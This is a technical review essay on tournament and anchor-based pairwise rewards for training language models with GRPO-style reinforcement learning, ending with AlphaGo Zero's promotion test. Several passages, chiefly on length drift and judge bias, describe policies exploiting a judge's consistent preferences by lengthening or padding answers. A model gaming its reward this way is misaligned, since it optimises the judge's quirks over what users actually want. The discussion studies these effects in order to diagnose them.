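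BRPO therefore skips a prompt if the mean reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. In a group of 16, this keeps only groups in which 4 to 12 answers beat the anchor. If the judge ranked the answers consistently and the anchor counted as losing to itself, BRPO would skip the prompt whenever the anchor was one of the best four or worst three answers. The filter thus tends to keep middling anchors, the kind that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found most informative for ranking models.

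Jia and colleagues first considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the anchor. They rejected this because the policy soon produced better answers. Finding the best answer would also have required ranking the whole group, which would have taken their judge many more comparisons.

They used BRPO to train Writing-Zero from a base model with no fine-tuning and Writing-R1 from a fine-tuned one. For comparison, they trained both starting models with GRPO and a conventional reward model. The in-house scores below come from a separate reward model that they trained on human judgments of answers to the test prompts.

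| Model | WritingBench | In-house writing test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, reward model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, reward model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests disagree about which method is better. Jia and colleagues distrust the 8.87 because that model's answers had become largely unreadable early in training, which WritingBench did not penalise. Human raters also compared answers to 166 prompts. Writing-R1 beat the fine-tuned model 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times. Against the model trained with the reward model, Writing-R1 won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

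Surprisingly, the BRPO judge was less accurate. It agreed with human preferences on only 57.5 and 54.8 per cent of pairs in two writing datasets, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the reward model. A judge that is barely better than chance can still train a policy over many comparisons if its mistakes are mostly random. A policy can also learn to exploit consistent weaknesses in a more accurate judge. But the experiment changed the judge, the anchor and the algorithm at once, so it doesn't isolate the random anchor's contribution.

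### From one anchor to a tournament

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a developer loses by comparing every answer with the same anchor. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to plan trips with tools such as map and train-ticket searches. The judge read the reasoning, tool calls and final plans of two attempts at a time and scored both. It judged each pair in both orders, so every comparison took two calls to the judge.

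They tried five ways of ranking a group of eight:

- **A single anchor.** The policy writes one answer by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, and seven by random sampling. The judge compares each of the seven with the greedy answer, and their scores determine the ranking.
- **Round-robin.** Every answer meets every other, and the share of wins determines the ranking.
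- **Seeded single elimination.** The single-anchor method gives a provisional ranking. A knockout tournament follows, in which first meets eighth, second meets seventh and so on. Answers that survive longer rank higher, with average scores separating those that go out in the same round.
- **Double elimination.** An answer goes out after two defeats, and the first pairings are random.
- **Swiss pairing.** In each of three rounds, answers with the same record meet. The number of wins determines the ranking, and the strength of the opponents breaks ties.

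The benchmark, Open-Travel, measures how often two language-model judges prefer the trained model's plan to one from a strong commercial model.

| Ranking method | Comparisons for a group of eight | Win rate on Open-Travel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 16.4 |
| Single anchor | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss pairing | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
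| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 |

The single anchor achieved about 70 per cent of round-robin's improvement with a quarter of the comparisons, and seeded elimination achieved nearly all of it with half the comparisons. Open-Travel has only 250 test requests, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. The improvement over the starting model is clear, but the order of the five methods is much less certain.

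There is nevertheless good reason to expect a single anchor to do worse. Suppose the judge gives only a win or a loss, and the anchor is the fourth-best of eight answers. The three better answers all win and the four worse ones all lose, so 9 of the 28 pairs receive identical rewards. If the anchor is the best answer, the other seven all lose and 21 pairs receive identical rewards. ArenaRL's judge gives scores, which helps, but it scores two good answers in separate calls, never side by side. If one scores 8.5 and the other 8.3, the difference may only reflect how strict the judge was in each call.

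The greedy answer comes from the current policy, so it improves as the policy does and never falls far behind, which avoids the saturation that affects a stored answer. However, comparisons with it don't distinguish well between answers in the same group. The knockout rounds partly correct this by matching the strongest answers directly against each other, but four of the eight answers play only one knockout match, and their order still depends partly on the anchor.

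A knockout is also sensitive to mistakes. If the best answer beats each rival with probability 0.7, it wins all three of its matches only 34 per cent of the time. Seeding reduces the effect of mistakes by keeping strong answers apart in the early rounds, which may be why it did better than double elimination with the same number of comparisons.

Larger groups helped more than any change of tournament format. With seeded elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8 per cent with groups of two to 32.5 per cent with groups of eight and 41.8 per cent with groups of sixteen. Moving from eight to sixteen also doubled the number of answers per update, so part of that gain may come from the extra data.

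With ordinary GRPO, in which the same judge scored each answer separately, the win rate stayed at 16.4 per cent. In those runs the judge read only the final answers, so some of ArenaRL's advantage may come from judging the whole process rather than from comparing answers.

### Full-sized rewards for tiny differences

Zhang and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to what they call discriminative collapse. As the policy improved, the judge gave nearly every answer a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers.

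Direct comparison can distinguish between good answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73 per cent of the time, however good both are.

ArenaRL goes further and guarantees the same spread in every group. It converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, then applies group normalisation. For a group of eight, the advantages are always

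$$+1.53,\; +1.09,\; +0.65,\; +0.22,\; -0.22,\; -0.65,\; -1.09,\; -1.53.$$

A group containing brilliant and terrible answers gets these advantages, and so does a group of eight equally good answers that the judge has ordered at random. Zhang and colleagues criticise GRPO for magnifying noise when scores are close together, but their own method also magnifies noise whenever the comparisons are unreliable. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, notes that GRPO depends entirely on a correct order within the group, and that any inversion pushes the policy the wrong way.

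Ranking answers together seems to reduce the noise in their rewards. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge evaluate the same answers repeatedly, either one at a time or by ranking the group in a single call. The average variance of an answer's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with joint ranking. The jointly ranked rewards are more stable but not necessarily more correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

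Using round-robin win rates without converting them to ranks or dividing by the standard deviation would preserve some information about how clear the differences are. If the judge orders eight answers perfectly consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. If every verdict is a coin toss, the expected variance is a third as large, giving a standard deviation of about 0.19. The coin-toss group would therefore produce smaller updates, but they would still be more than half the size of the consistent group's. Averaging the judge's win probabilities instead of counting verdicts would do better, because a judge that reported 0.5 for every pair would produce no update.

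The problem probably gets worse during training as the policy's answers become more alike. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO in groups of eight. They multiplied a reward model's score by a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, yet the average number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.33 to 3.51. They prove that subtracting the group's mean removes more than half the weight of a simple pairwise diversity bonus, and all of it in groups of two. A developer who adds such a bonus may therefore get much less diversity than expected.

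### Why the reward curve shows no progress

Round-robin win rates always average 1/2, as in other forms of self-play, and so do ArenaRL's rank-based rewards. Gao and colleagues prove that changing the policy cannot raise the mean reward in such a scheme, although GRPO still produces an update. The reward curve therefore stays flat whether or not the model improves.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that their reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because each answer's opponents change with the sampling, the pairings and the policy. They used the curve only to check that the reward calculation was working normally, and measured progress with an outside benchmark.

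Their method places eight answers at random in a knockout tournament and gives one point for each win. It repeats this $M$ times with new pairings, then rescales the total points so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. With a single tournament, the winner has three points, four answers have none, and the average reward is always 0.29.

With several tournaments, the average can change, but a rise could mean that the judge has become less consistent. If the same answer wins all three tournaments and another never wins a match, the average is again 0.29. If the verdicts are so inconsistent that the top answer has only five points, the average rises to 0.53. Yang and colleagues also add a point for following the required format, so the total reward can rise simply because the model has learned the format.

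They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web searches. The scores come from Deep Research Bench, on which the untrained model scored 32.1.

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Score after one pass through the data | Score after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
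| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the best tournament setting after each pass, which beat round-robin by 6.0 points after the first and 4.5 after the second. But the best setting changed between passes, and each result comes from a single training run. Three knockouts scored six points higher than four after the first pass, but seven points lower after the second. The average scores across all ten tournament settings they tried, including a version that picked two winners from each set of four, were 47.1 and 51.8, only about one point above round-robin. These results support the conclusion that repeated knockouts match round-robin in less training time (63 hours for two knockouts, compared with 89 for round-robin), but not that they produce better models.

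The results also offer some support for comparing answers over scoring each one separately. With GRPO and a single score for each answer, the model reached 38.6 after the first pass and then fell back to 32.1, the untrained model's level. However, GDPO, which normalises the scores for each criterion separately, reached 50.7 after two passes without comparing answers.

### When the whole group drifts

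The judge used to train these models also scored the benchmark. To check whether the models had only learned to satisfy that judge, Yang and colleagues had another model rescore the checkpoints from the first pass. The knockout models still beat the round-robin model by 3 to 8 points, but four knockouts now scored higher than three (43.1 to 38.7), the reverse of the original judge's ranking.

A consistent bias is more dangerous to this kind of training than random error. Suppose the judge slightly prefers longer answers. The longest answers in each group then win more often, and the policy learns to write longer ones. In the next group all the answers are longer, but the longest still win more often, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers. If each update made answers 2 per cent longer, they would be 2.7 times as long after 50 updates. The average reward would not change, because each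 answer's opponents would be longer too.

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *SERL*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the model as its own judge, rewarding each of four answers for its wins against the other three. Their full method counts only comparisons between answers whose lengths are within about 20 per cent of each other, and gives more credit to a shorter winner. Summaries stayed at around 600 tokens with these rules, but without them the average length passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations.

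The model still improved with the length control. After training, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to the original model's 63 per cent of the time. Ou and colleagues tracked this kind of win rate against the unchanged starting model throughout training, which let them measure progress when the reward could not. A plot of average length would reveal a length bias, but the win rate might not, because the outside judge may share the bias.

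A stored anchor does not remove the bias either, but the reward for exploiting the bias saturates, whereas competition within the group puts no such limit on it. *RRC* compares the two approaches directly.

Comparing answers within a group limits the judge's bias to features that vary between them, because a feature that every answer shares gives none of them an advantage. If the judge favors a flattering closing remark, for example, that bias stops affecting training once the policy ends every answer with the same one. A bias toward longer answers can persist, because length can always increase.

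Drift also doesn't always happen. The answers from Jia and colleagues' reward-model baseline averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of unnecessary explanation of how well the answer met the request. Writing-Zero's answers averaged 1,292, including 58 of such explanation. Their judge apparently rewarded padding less than the reward model did, and this probably mattered more than where the anchor came from.

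### When correctness no longer separates the answers

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so training doesn't have to depend on a judge's preferences. But if all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, the group gives GRPO no training signal. *EFRame* (2025) warns that adding a secondary reward, such as one for brevity, lets that reward determine all the advantages in such a group, so training can reward a wrong answer merely for being short.

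*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament only for groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. A judge that knows the correct answer compares the written solutions in pairs and may declare a tie. In mixed groups, the reward depends on correctness alone. During training of Mistral's Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, a little under half of all groups went to the judge. Early on, most of these were all wrong, but all-correct groups became more common as the model improved.

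Reasoning Arena-Live, the version that needs fewer comparisons, starts judging before the whole group is finished. Each new solution is compared with the best, the median and the worst of those already finished. The second solution has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so a group of eight needs at most $1 + 2 + 5 \times 3 = 18$ comparisons instead of 28. Raw win rates would be unfair because some solutions face stronger opponents than others. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit Bradley–Terry scores, which account for opponents' strength, to the results and rescale them from 0 to 1.

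| Reward | Judge comparisons or scores per group, averaged over all groups | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 46.3 |
| Judge's separate scores, all groups | 8.0 | 47.3 |
| Round-robin, all groups | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| Correctness, with separate scores where it fails | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Correctness, with round-robin where it fails | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Correctness, with the live tournament where it fails | 7.7 | 53.9 |

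Most of the improvement came from getting some signal from groups that would otherwise be wasted. When the judge marked only those groups, scoring each solution separately added five points, and comparing solutions added about two more. The live tournament did about as well as round-robin, as seeded elimination did on Open-Travel. The live tournament also halved the number of solutions the policy had to generate for each update, because training no longer discarded uniform groups and sampled replacements. Each update took 27 per cent less time, though this doesn't account for the judge's additional hardware.

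The method still magnifies small differences. In one group where every answer was correct, the judge preferred a solution because it stated a condition that the other left implicit. Rescaling could turn such a slight preference into a large difference in reward. Allowing ties should help if the judge uses them.

Groups in which every solution is wrong carry a different risk, because some wrong solutions must receive positive advantages unless the judge ties them all. For one problem whose correct answer was 27, the judge preferred a solution that gave 20 to one that gave 41. It credited the solution for looking for a pattern in small cases, which is a sensible approach, but also for being numerically closer, which is weak evidence of good reasoning. The benchmark results suggest that such verdicts did more good than harm overall.

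Because correctness still decides the reward in more than half the groups, a judge's bias distorts the policy less. The developer can also track progress by the share of problems the model solves, which does not depend on any opponent.

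## Ranking-based Reward Construction: several fixed answers instead of one

Competition within a group keeps the opponents close to the policy's own level but sets no fixed standard. A single stored answer provides one, but the policy soon surpasses it. *RRC*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Northeastern University in Shenyang and elsewhere, stores several answers to each prompt and rewards a response for how many of them it beats. The researchers also trained models on wins within the group, using the same judges and prompts, to allow a direct comparison between fixed and moving opponents.

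### Two ways of counting wins

Under the group rule, each of the $m$ responses meets the other $m - 1$. Under the anchor rule, each response meets $n$ answers that the reference policy wrote before training. Both rules multiply the number of wins by 0.1:

$$r_{\text{group}}(y_i) = 0.1 \times \#\{j \neq i : y_i \succ y_j\}, \qquad r_{\text{anchor}}(y_i) = 0.1 \times \#\{k : y_i \succ a_k\}.$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses, A, B, C and D, and the judge consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to D. When each response is compared with four stored anchors, A and B beat all four, C beats two and D beats one.

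| Response | Wins in the group | Advantage | Anchors beaten | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 4 | +0.96 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 4 | +0.96 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.35 |

A and B both beat every anchor, so comparing them with the anchors can't separate them. It does show that C is further behind B than D is behind C, which the group rule doesn't. With a consistent judge, the group rule always gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however much the answers differ. *RRC* claims that both rules reflect the size of quality differences. For the group rule, that is true only to the extent that the judge's verdicts are random, so that a slightly better answer wins only slightly more than half the time.

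### The anchor rule usually needs more comparisons

The group rule takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons and the anchor rule takes $m \cdot n$. *RRC* presents the anchor rule as needing fewer. It also says the number for the group rule grows like $m \log m$, when it grows like $m^2$, and so understates the advantage of anchors as groups grow. But anchors save comparisons only if $n < (m-1)/2$, a condition that the paper calls typical but that its main experiments don't meet. With $m = n = 8$, the group rule needs 28 comparisons and the anchor rule needs 64. Eight anchors save comparisons only with groups of 18 or more.

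The group rule needs fewer comparisons because each one counts for two responses. Each response is compared with seven others under the group rule and with eight anchors under the anchor rule, so both rules give nearly the same amount of evidence about it.

Training with anchors was nonetheless faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2. The researchers point out that they wrote the anchors in advance, which took about an hour, but this doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. The difference may come from waiting, because a response can be compared with stored anchors as soon as it is finished, whereas two responses in a group can't be compared until both are. Zhou and colleagues object to round-robins partly for this reason, since the slowest answer delays its comparisons with all the others. The results of asking the judge eight times about each pair are consistent with this. Doing so added 448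 queries per group and 1.2 hours of training under the anchor rule, but 196 queries and 2.0 hours under the group rule. The anchor rule therefore seems to be faster because of scheduling, and it would be the more expensive of the two for a developer who pays for each call to a judge.

### Results on AlpacaEval 2

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. In the results below, the policy reasoned in writing before answering, and the judge saw only the answer. The judges were Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 then compared the trained models' answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, with a correction for length.

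| Reward | Win rate with 3B judge (%) | Win rate with 8B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| Conventional reward model | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Judge's probability of beating one greedy answer | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Wins within the group of eight | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins against eight fixed anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Group wins, eight votes per pair and repair of cycles | 37.8 | 40.0 |
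| Anchor wins, eight votes per pair | 37.5 | 41.3 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives each figure a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the differences of 0.6 and 0.7 between the two rules don't mean much on their own. Across all five benchmarks, with and without written reasoning, and including a second policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the anchor rule scored higher than the group rule in 25 of 30 comparisons (without repeated votes). That advantage is fairly consistent, though the 30 comparisons come from only six pairs of training runs.

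The gain over the single greedy answer is larger, at 4.4 points with the smaller judge and 3.6 with the larger. Not all of it can be attributed to having eight fixed anchors instead of one, because the methods differ in other ways. The baseline's anchor is generated by the current policy, so it improves during training instead of staying fixed. The baseline also uses the judge's probability as the reward, while the other methods count verdicts. The probability carries little more information than the verdict, though, because a judge that reasons before deciding nearly always gives a probability close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that graded answers one at a time, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Finally, the baseline makes only eight comparisons per group.

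To see whether the extra judging explained the gain, the researchers gave the single-anchor baseline more queries. With the 3B judge, a majority vote over repeated comparisons scored 32.8 and an average of the probabilities scored 30.1, both well below the 35.8 for eight anchors. Repeating the comparison with one anchor makes the verdict more reliable, but the result is still a win or a loss, whereas comparisons with eight anchors can place a response at any of nine levels.

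The variety of opponents probably matters more here than whether they stay fixed. The group rule's opponents change with the policy, as the greedy answer does, yet the rule did about as well as the fixed anchors. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a single greedy anchor less effective than a round-robin in ArenaRL.

### More anchors and more votes

With the 3B judge, performance rose with the number of anchors for groups of both eight and sixteen. Most of the gain came from the first 8 or 16 anchors, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. *RRC* suggests that a very large set of anchors contains many near-duplicates.

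Duplicates would explain a plateau better than a fall. If all the anchors come from the reference policy, the share of them that a response beats is an estimate of its win rate against that policy. More anchors make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. For a response that wins half the time, the standard error is 0.18 with eight anchors, 0.13 with sixteen and 0.03 with 256. At 256, little noise remains, and the method amounts to training against a fixed opponent with a precisely measured win rate.

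A second reward may have caused the fall. When the policy reasons before answering, it earns one extra point for using the required format. At 0.1 points per win, eight anchors can add at most 0.8 points, which is less than the format reward, while 256 anchors could add up to 25.6 points and make the format reward almost negligible. The researchers saw performance decline under the group rule when they raised the value of a win above 1. They attribute this to amplified noise, but group normalisation cancels any common multiplier, so the multiplier can matter only by changing the weight of wins relative to the format reward. Using 256 anchors may also have hurt performance by changing that relative weight.

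Taking eight votes per pair improved the AlpacaEval 2 score in all four cases in the table, but it also makes each anchor saturate sooner. If the judge prefers a response to an anchor 80 per cent of the time, the response wins the vote 99 per cent of the time, counting a 4–4 tie as a win, as the anchor rule does. A response that the judge prefers 99 per cent of the time wins practically every vote. The vote therefore almost erases a difference between the two responses that single verdicts would have revealed on average. The reduction in noise evidently outweighed this loss, at least over the length of these runs.

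### Repairing circular judgments

The group rule can produce cycles. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each. If the judge voted 5–3 for D over A and 7–1 in every other pair, the vote for D over A looks like a mistake. Discarding it gives the order A, B, C, D.

*RRC* automates this with the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding that ranking can take too long, so the method approximates it by accepting the most lopsided verdicts first and discarding any later verdict that would complete a cycle. A response's reward then depends on how many others it outranks. This repair raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller models and 1.9 with the larger ones.

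The second figure is hard to reconcile with the main results. Eight votes and the repair together raised the group rule's score by only 1.3 points with the 8B judge. If the test of the repair also used eight votes, voting alone must have lowered the score by 0.6 points. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, and it could also account for much of the repair's apparent benefit.

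*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, with five random seeds for each method. It first measured how often judges produced a cycle among four candidate answers. The rate was 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. It would be 62.5 per cent for a judge that tossed a coin for every pair.

They then trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and tested it on Arena-Hard.

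| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None: plain win rates | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Remove verdicts at random | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Reverse the suspect verdicts | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Fit scores by least squares (HodgeRank) | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Remove the suspect verdicts | 52.9 | 1.1 |

Removing the right verdicts helped, but removing random ones did not. The gain of 1.3 points is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The method also beat plain win rates by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four judge prompts, and the gain was smallest with the prompt that produced the fewest cycles. But scores for apparently the same setup differ by about a point between two of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, so the benefit is roughly as large as the variation between experiments.

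Repairing cycles makes sense if they are mistakes. If the preferences really are circular, repair picks a winner where none exists, and the policy loses the incentive self-play would have given it to mix its answers. Like ArenaRL, repair also gives the group evenly spaced rewards, which risks magnifying noise.

The anchor rule doesn't need to repair inconsistent judgments, because it never compares two responses or two anchors with each other, but this doesn't make its judge any more consistent. If one response beats the first anchor and loses to the second, while another does the reverse, the rule counts one win for each response.

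### The argument that moving anchors distort the gradient

*RRC* also makes a theoretical case for fixed anchors. When the current policy writes the anchor $a$ as well as the response $y$, a change in the weights affects both. For one anchor, leaving out the factor of 0.1, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

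The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The paper calls the second "baseline drift" and argues that it makes training noisier and less stable. The second term is zero when the anchors come from a fixed reference policy.

The argument fails because $J$ is the policy's win rate against itself. That is 1/2 for every policy, so the whole gradient is zero and the two terms must cancel. Swapping the names of $y$ and $a$ in the second term confirms it:

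$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(a \succ y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - P(y \succ a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[P(y \succ a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The last step holds because probabilities add up to one, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ zero. A policy trained on both terms would therefore learn nothing, which is a different failure from instability.

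Practical algorithms leave out the second term. They treat the anchor as fixed text and change only the probability of the response that earned the reward. The group rule does the same, even though each response in the group is also an opponent for the others. Each response's update depends on its own wins, and the average reward in a group of eight stays at 0.35 throughout training.

A weaker version of the argument holds, because the policy's opponents improve between updates. A response that beats five of its seven rivals early in training might beat only two of seven later. Group normalisation removes any part of that drop shared by all the responses, so the changing opponents become a serious problem mainly when preferences are circular.

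The anchor rule's small advantage in the benchmarks is consistent with a steadier target, but it is weak evidence of stability over a long run, because the researchers picked the checkpoint from each run that did best on 500 validation prompts. A run could have produced a good checkpoint and later begun to cycle, or stopped improving because it had beaten all its anchors.

### Spreading the anchors out

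Eight samples from one reference policy are likely to be of similar quality. *Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) instead uses a small set of reference answers chosen to cover a range of quality, ranked before training and then kept fixed. Each response is compared with every reference answer, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This method outperformed existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its outputs.

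The advance ranking doesn't enter the reward directly, since a win over the best reference answer counts the same as a win over the worst. It presumably serves to check that the reference answers cover a range of quality. Counting wins equally loses none of the information the verdicts hold about a response's score, provided that the judge fits Bradley–Terry and every response is compared with the same reference answers.

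The benefit of spreading out the anchors follows from the slope of the reward, which is the average of the single-anchor slopes, $p(1-p)$. The table compares anchors that are all weak, evenly spread or all strong.

| Response's score | Slope, all anchors at 0 | Slope, anchors at 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Slope, all anchors at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
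| 4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.094 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

Spread-out anchors never give the steepest possible slope, but the slope stays near 0.1 from 0 to 6. Clustered anchors work well only over a narrow range.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the size of a reward difference matters only relative to the randomness in the verdicts. For example, if two responses have scores of 4 and 5 and all eight anchors have a score of 0, the better response wins an average of 0.09 more comparisons than the other. With two anchors at each of 0, 2, 4 and 6, it wins 0.93 more. Verdicts against closely matched anchors are also more random, but the difference relative to that randomness is still about three times as large as when all the anchors score 0.

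Sampling more anchors from the reference policy is a poor substitute for adding better ones. If quality is roughly normally distributed, the best of eight samples is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is about 2.8 above it. Using 32 times as many anchors only doubles the best one's distance above the mean, and most of the others are still near the middle. Including a few answers from a stronger model extends the range with far fewer anchors.

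The reward saturates again once the policy passes the top anchor, however widely the anchors are spread. At a score of 8 in the table, the anchor at 6 provides most of the remaining slope, and comparisons with the other three add almost nothing. At 10, even the top anchor provides little slope.

Using many anchors that the responses beat can also hide the problem. Suppose again that every response is better than every anchor, and that the judge gets 2 per cent of comparisons wrong. With one anchor, about 15 per cent of groups of eight responses contain a loss. With eight anchors and independent mistakes, about 73 per cent do. The developer would see varied rewards and updates that look healthy, although judge errors caused every difference in reward. If one response loses a single comparison and the other seven win all of theirs, the losing response's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it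 had been the only one to lose against a single anchor.

The average share of anchors beaten is a better warning sign than the number of groups with varied rewards. When that share gets close to one, the developer needs stronger anchors. Zhou and colleagues' live tournament draws them automatically from the current group, but then there is no fixed standard. A developer who replaces anchors by hand keeps the standard fixed between replacements, but the reward jumps at each one.

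## AlphaGo Zero's promotion test: playing against the best so far

A developer who replaces stored anchors by hand has to decide when to do it. DeepMind used a promotion test for this decision when it trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go without human games.

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network looks at a board position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search uses the network to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three processes that run in parallel:

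1. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself in each iteration, using search for every move.
2. An optimiser trains a network on the most recent 500,000 games to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner. It saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
3. An evaluator plays 400 games between each checkpoint and the best player. If the checkpoint wins more than 55 per cent, it becomes the best player.

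The best player so far plays both sides of every training game, and the network in training earns no reward for beating it. Rewards therefore can't saturate as they do against a stored answer. The network improves by learning to suggest moves that the best player found only by searching. When a checkpoint passes the promotion test, it becomes the best player, and the network then learns from its games. If a checkpoint fails, the optimiser still keeps training the same network, and the next checkpoint gets its own test.

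### What 400 games can detect

If two players are equally strong, the number of wins in 400 games has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. A checkpoint needs at least 221 wins, about two standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one from KataGo, a later open-source Go program, and with a single game or verdict.

| Challenger's true win rate (%) | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test (%) | Wins at least 100 of 200 games, as in KataGo (%) | Wins a single comparison (%) |
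|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | under 0.01 | 9 | 45 |
| 48 | 0.2 | 31 | 48 |
| 50 | 2 | 53 | 50 |
| 52 | 11 | 74 | 52 |
| 55 | 48 | 93 | 55 |
| 60 | 98 | 99.8 | 60 |

AlphaGo Zero's test almost never promotes a weaker player, but it also rejects about nine in ten checkpoints that would win 52 per cent of games in the long run. Chance decides whether a checkpoint near the threshold passes. The forum thread *LZ's progression* quotes a match log from Leela Zero, an open replication of AlphaGo Zero. The log lists the same two networks twice, once as a pass with 55.08 per cent of 708 games and once as a fail with 53.95 per cent of 923, though the two entries may share games.

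A three-day run of 700,000 steps produced 700 checkpoints, and testing them took only about 280,000 games, compared with 4.9 million for training.

Other rules can use fewer games. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) stops a match as soon as a 95 per cent confidence interval for the challenger's win rate excludes one half, or keeps the old player once the interval is narrower than 0.1. A close match then takes nearly 400 games, but a lopsided one ends early. Checking the interval repeatedly makes a false winner more likely, and the paper notes that the confidence level is not exactly 95 per cent. The promotion threshold matters too. In a small AlphaZero-style system, *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (2019) found that a threshold of 60 per cent gave the highest final rating, while 70 per cent made progress too slow.

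### AlphaZero drops the test

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It updates one network continually and always generates games with the latest weights. It omits both the evaluation step and the selection of a best player (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

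AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. If the two were equally strong, AlphaZero would do that well about 3 per cent of the time. AlphaZero also overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 8 hours of training, while AlphaGo Zero took 36. But AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and DeepMind had also changed how it tuned the search and treated the board's symmetries, so these results don't show how much difference dropping the test made.

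In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained two small Go networks from scratch for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one with AlphaZero's, and the AlphaZero-style network won all 100 games between them. They hypothesize that AlphaZero's processes spend less time waiting for one another and so get more done on the same hardware. If so, the result mainly reflects idle time, and a promotion test that ran in the background might slow training much less. The first 12 hours are also when a network improves fastest, so learning from an outdated player does the most harm then.

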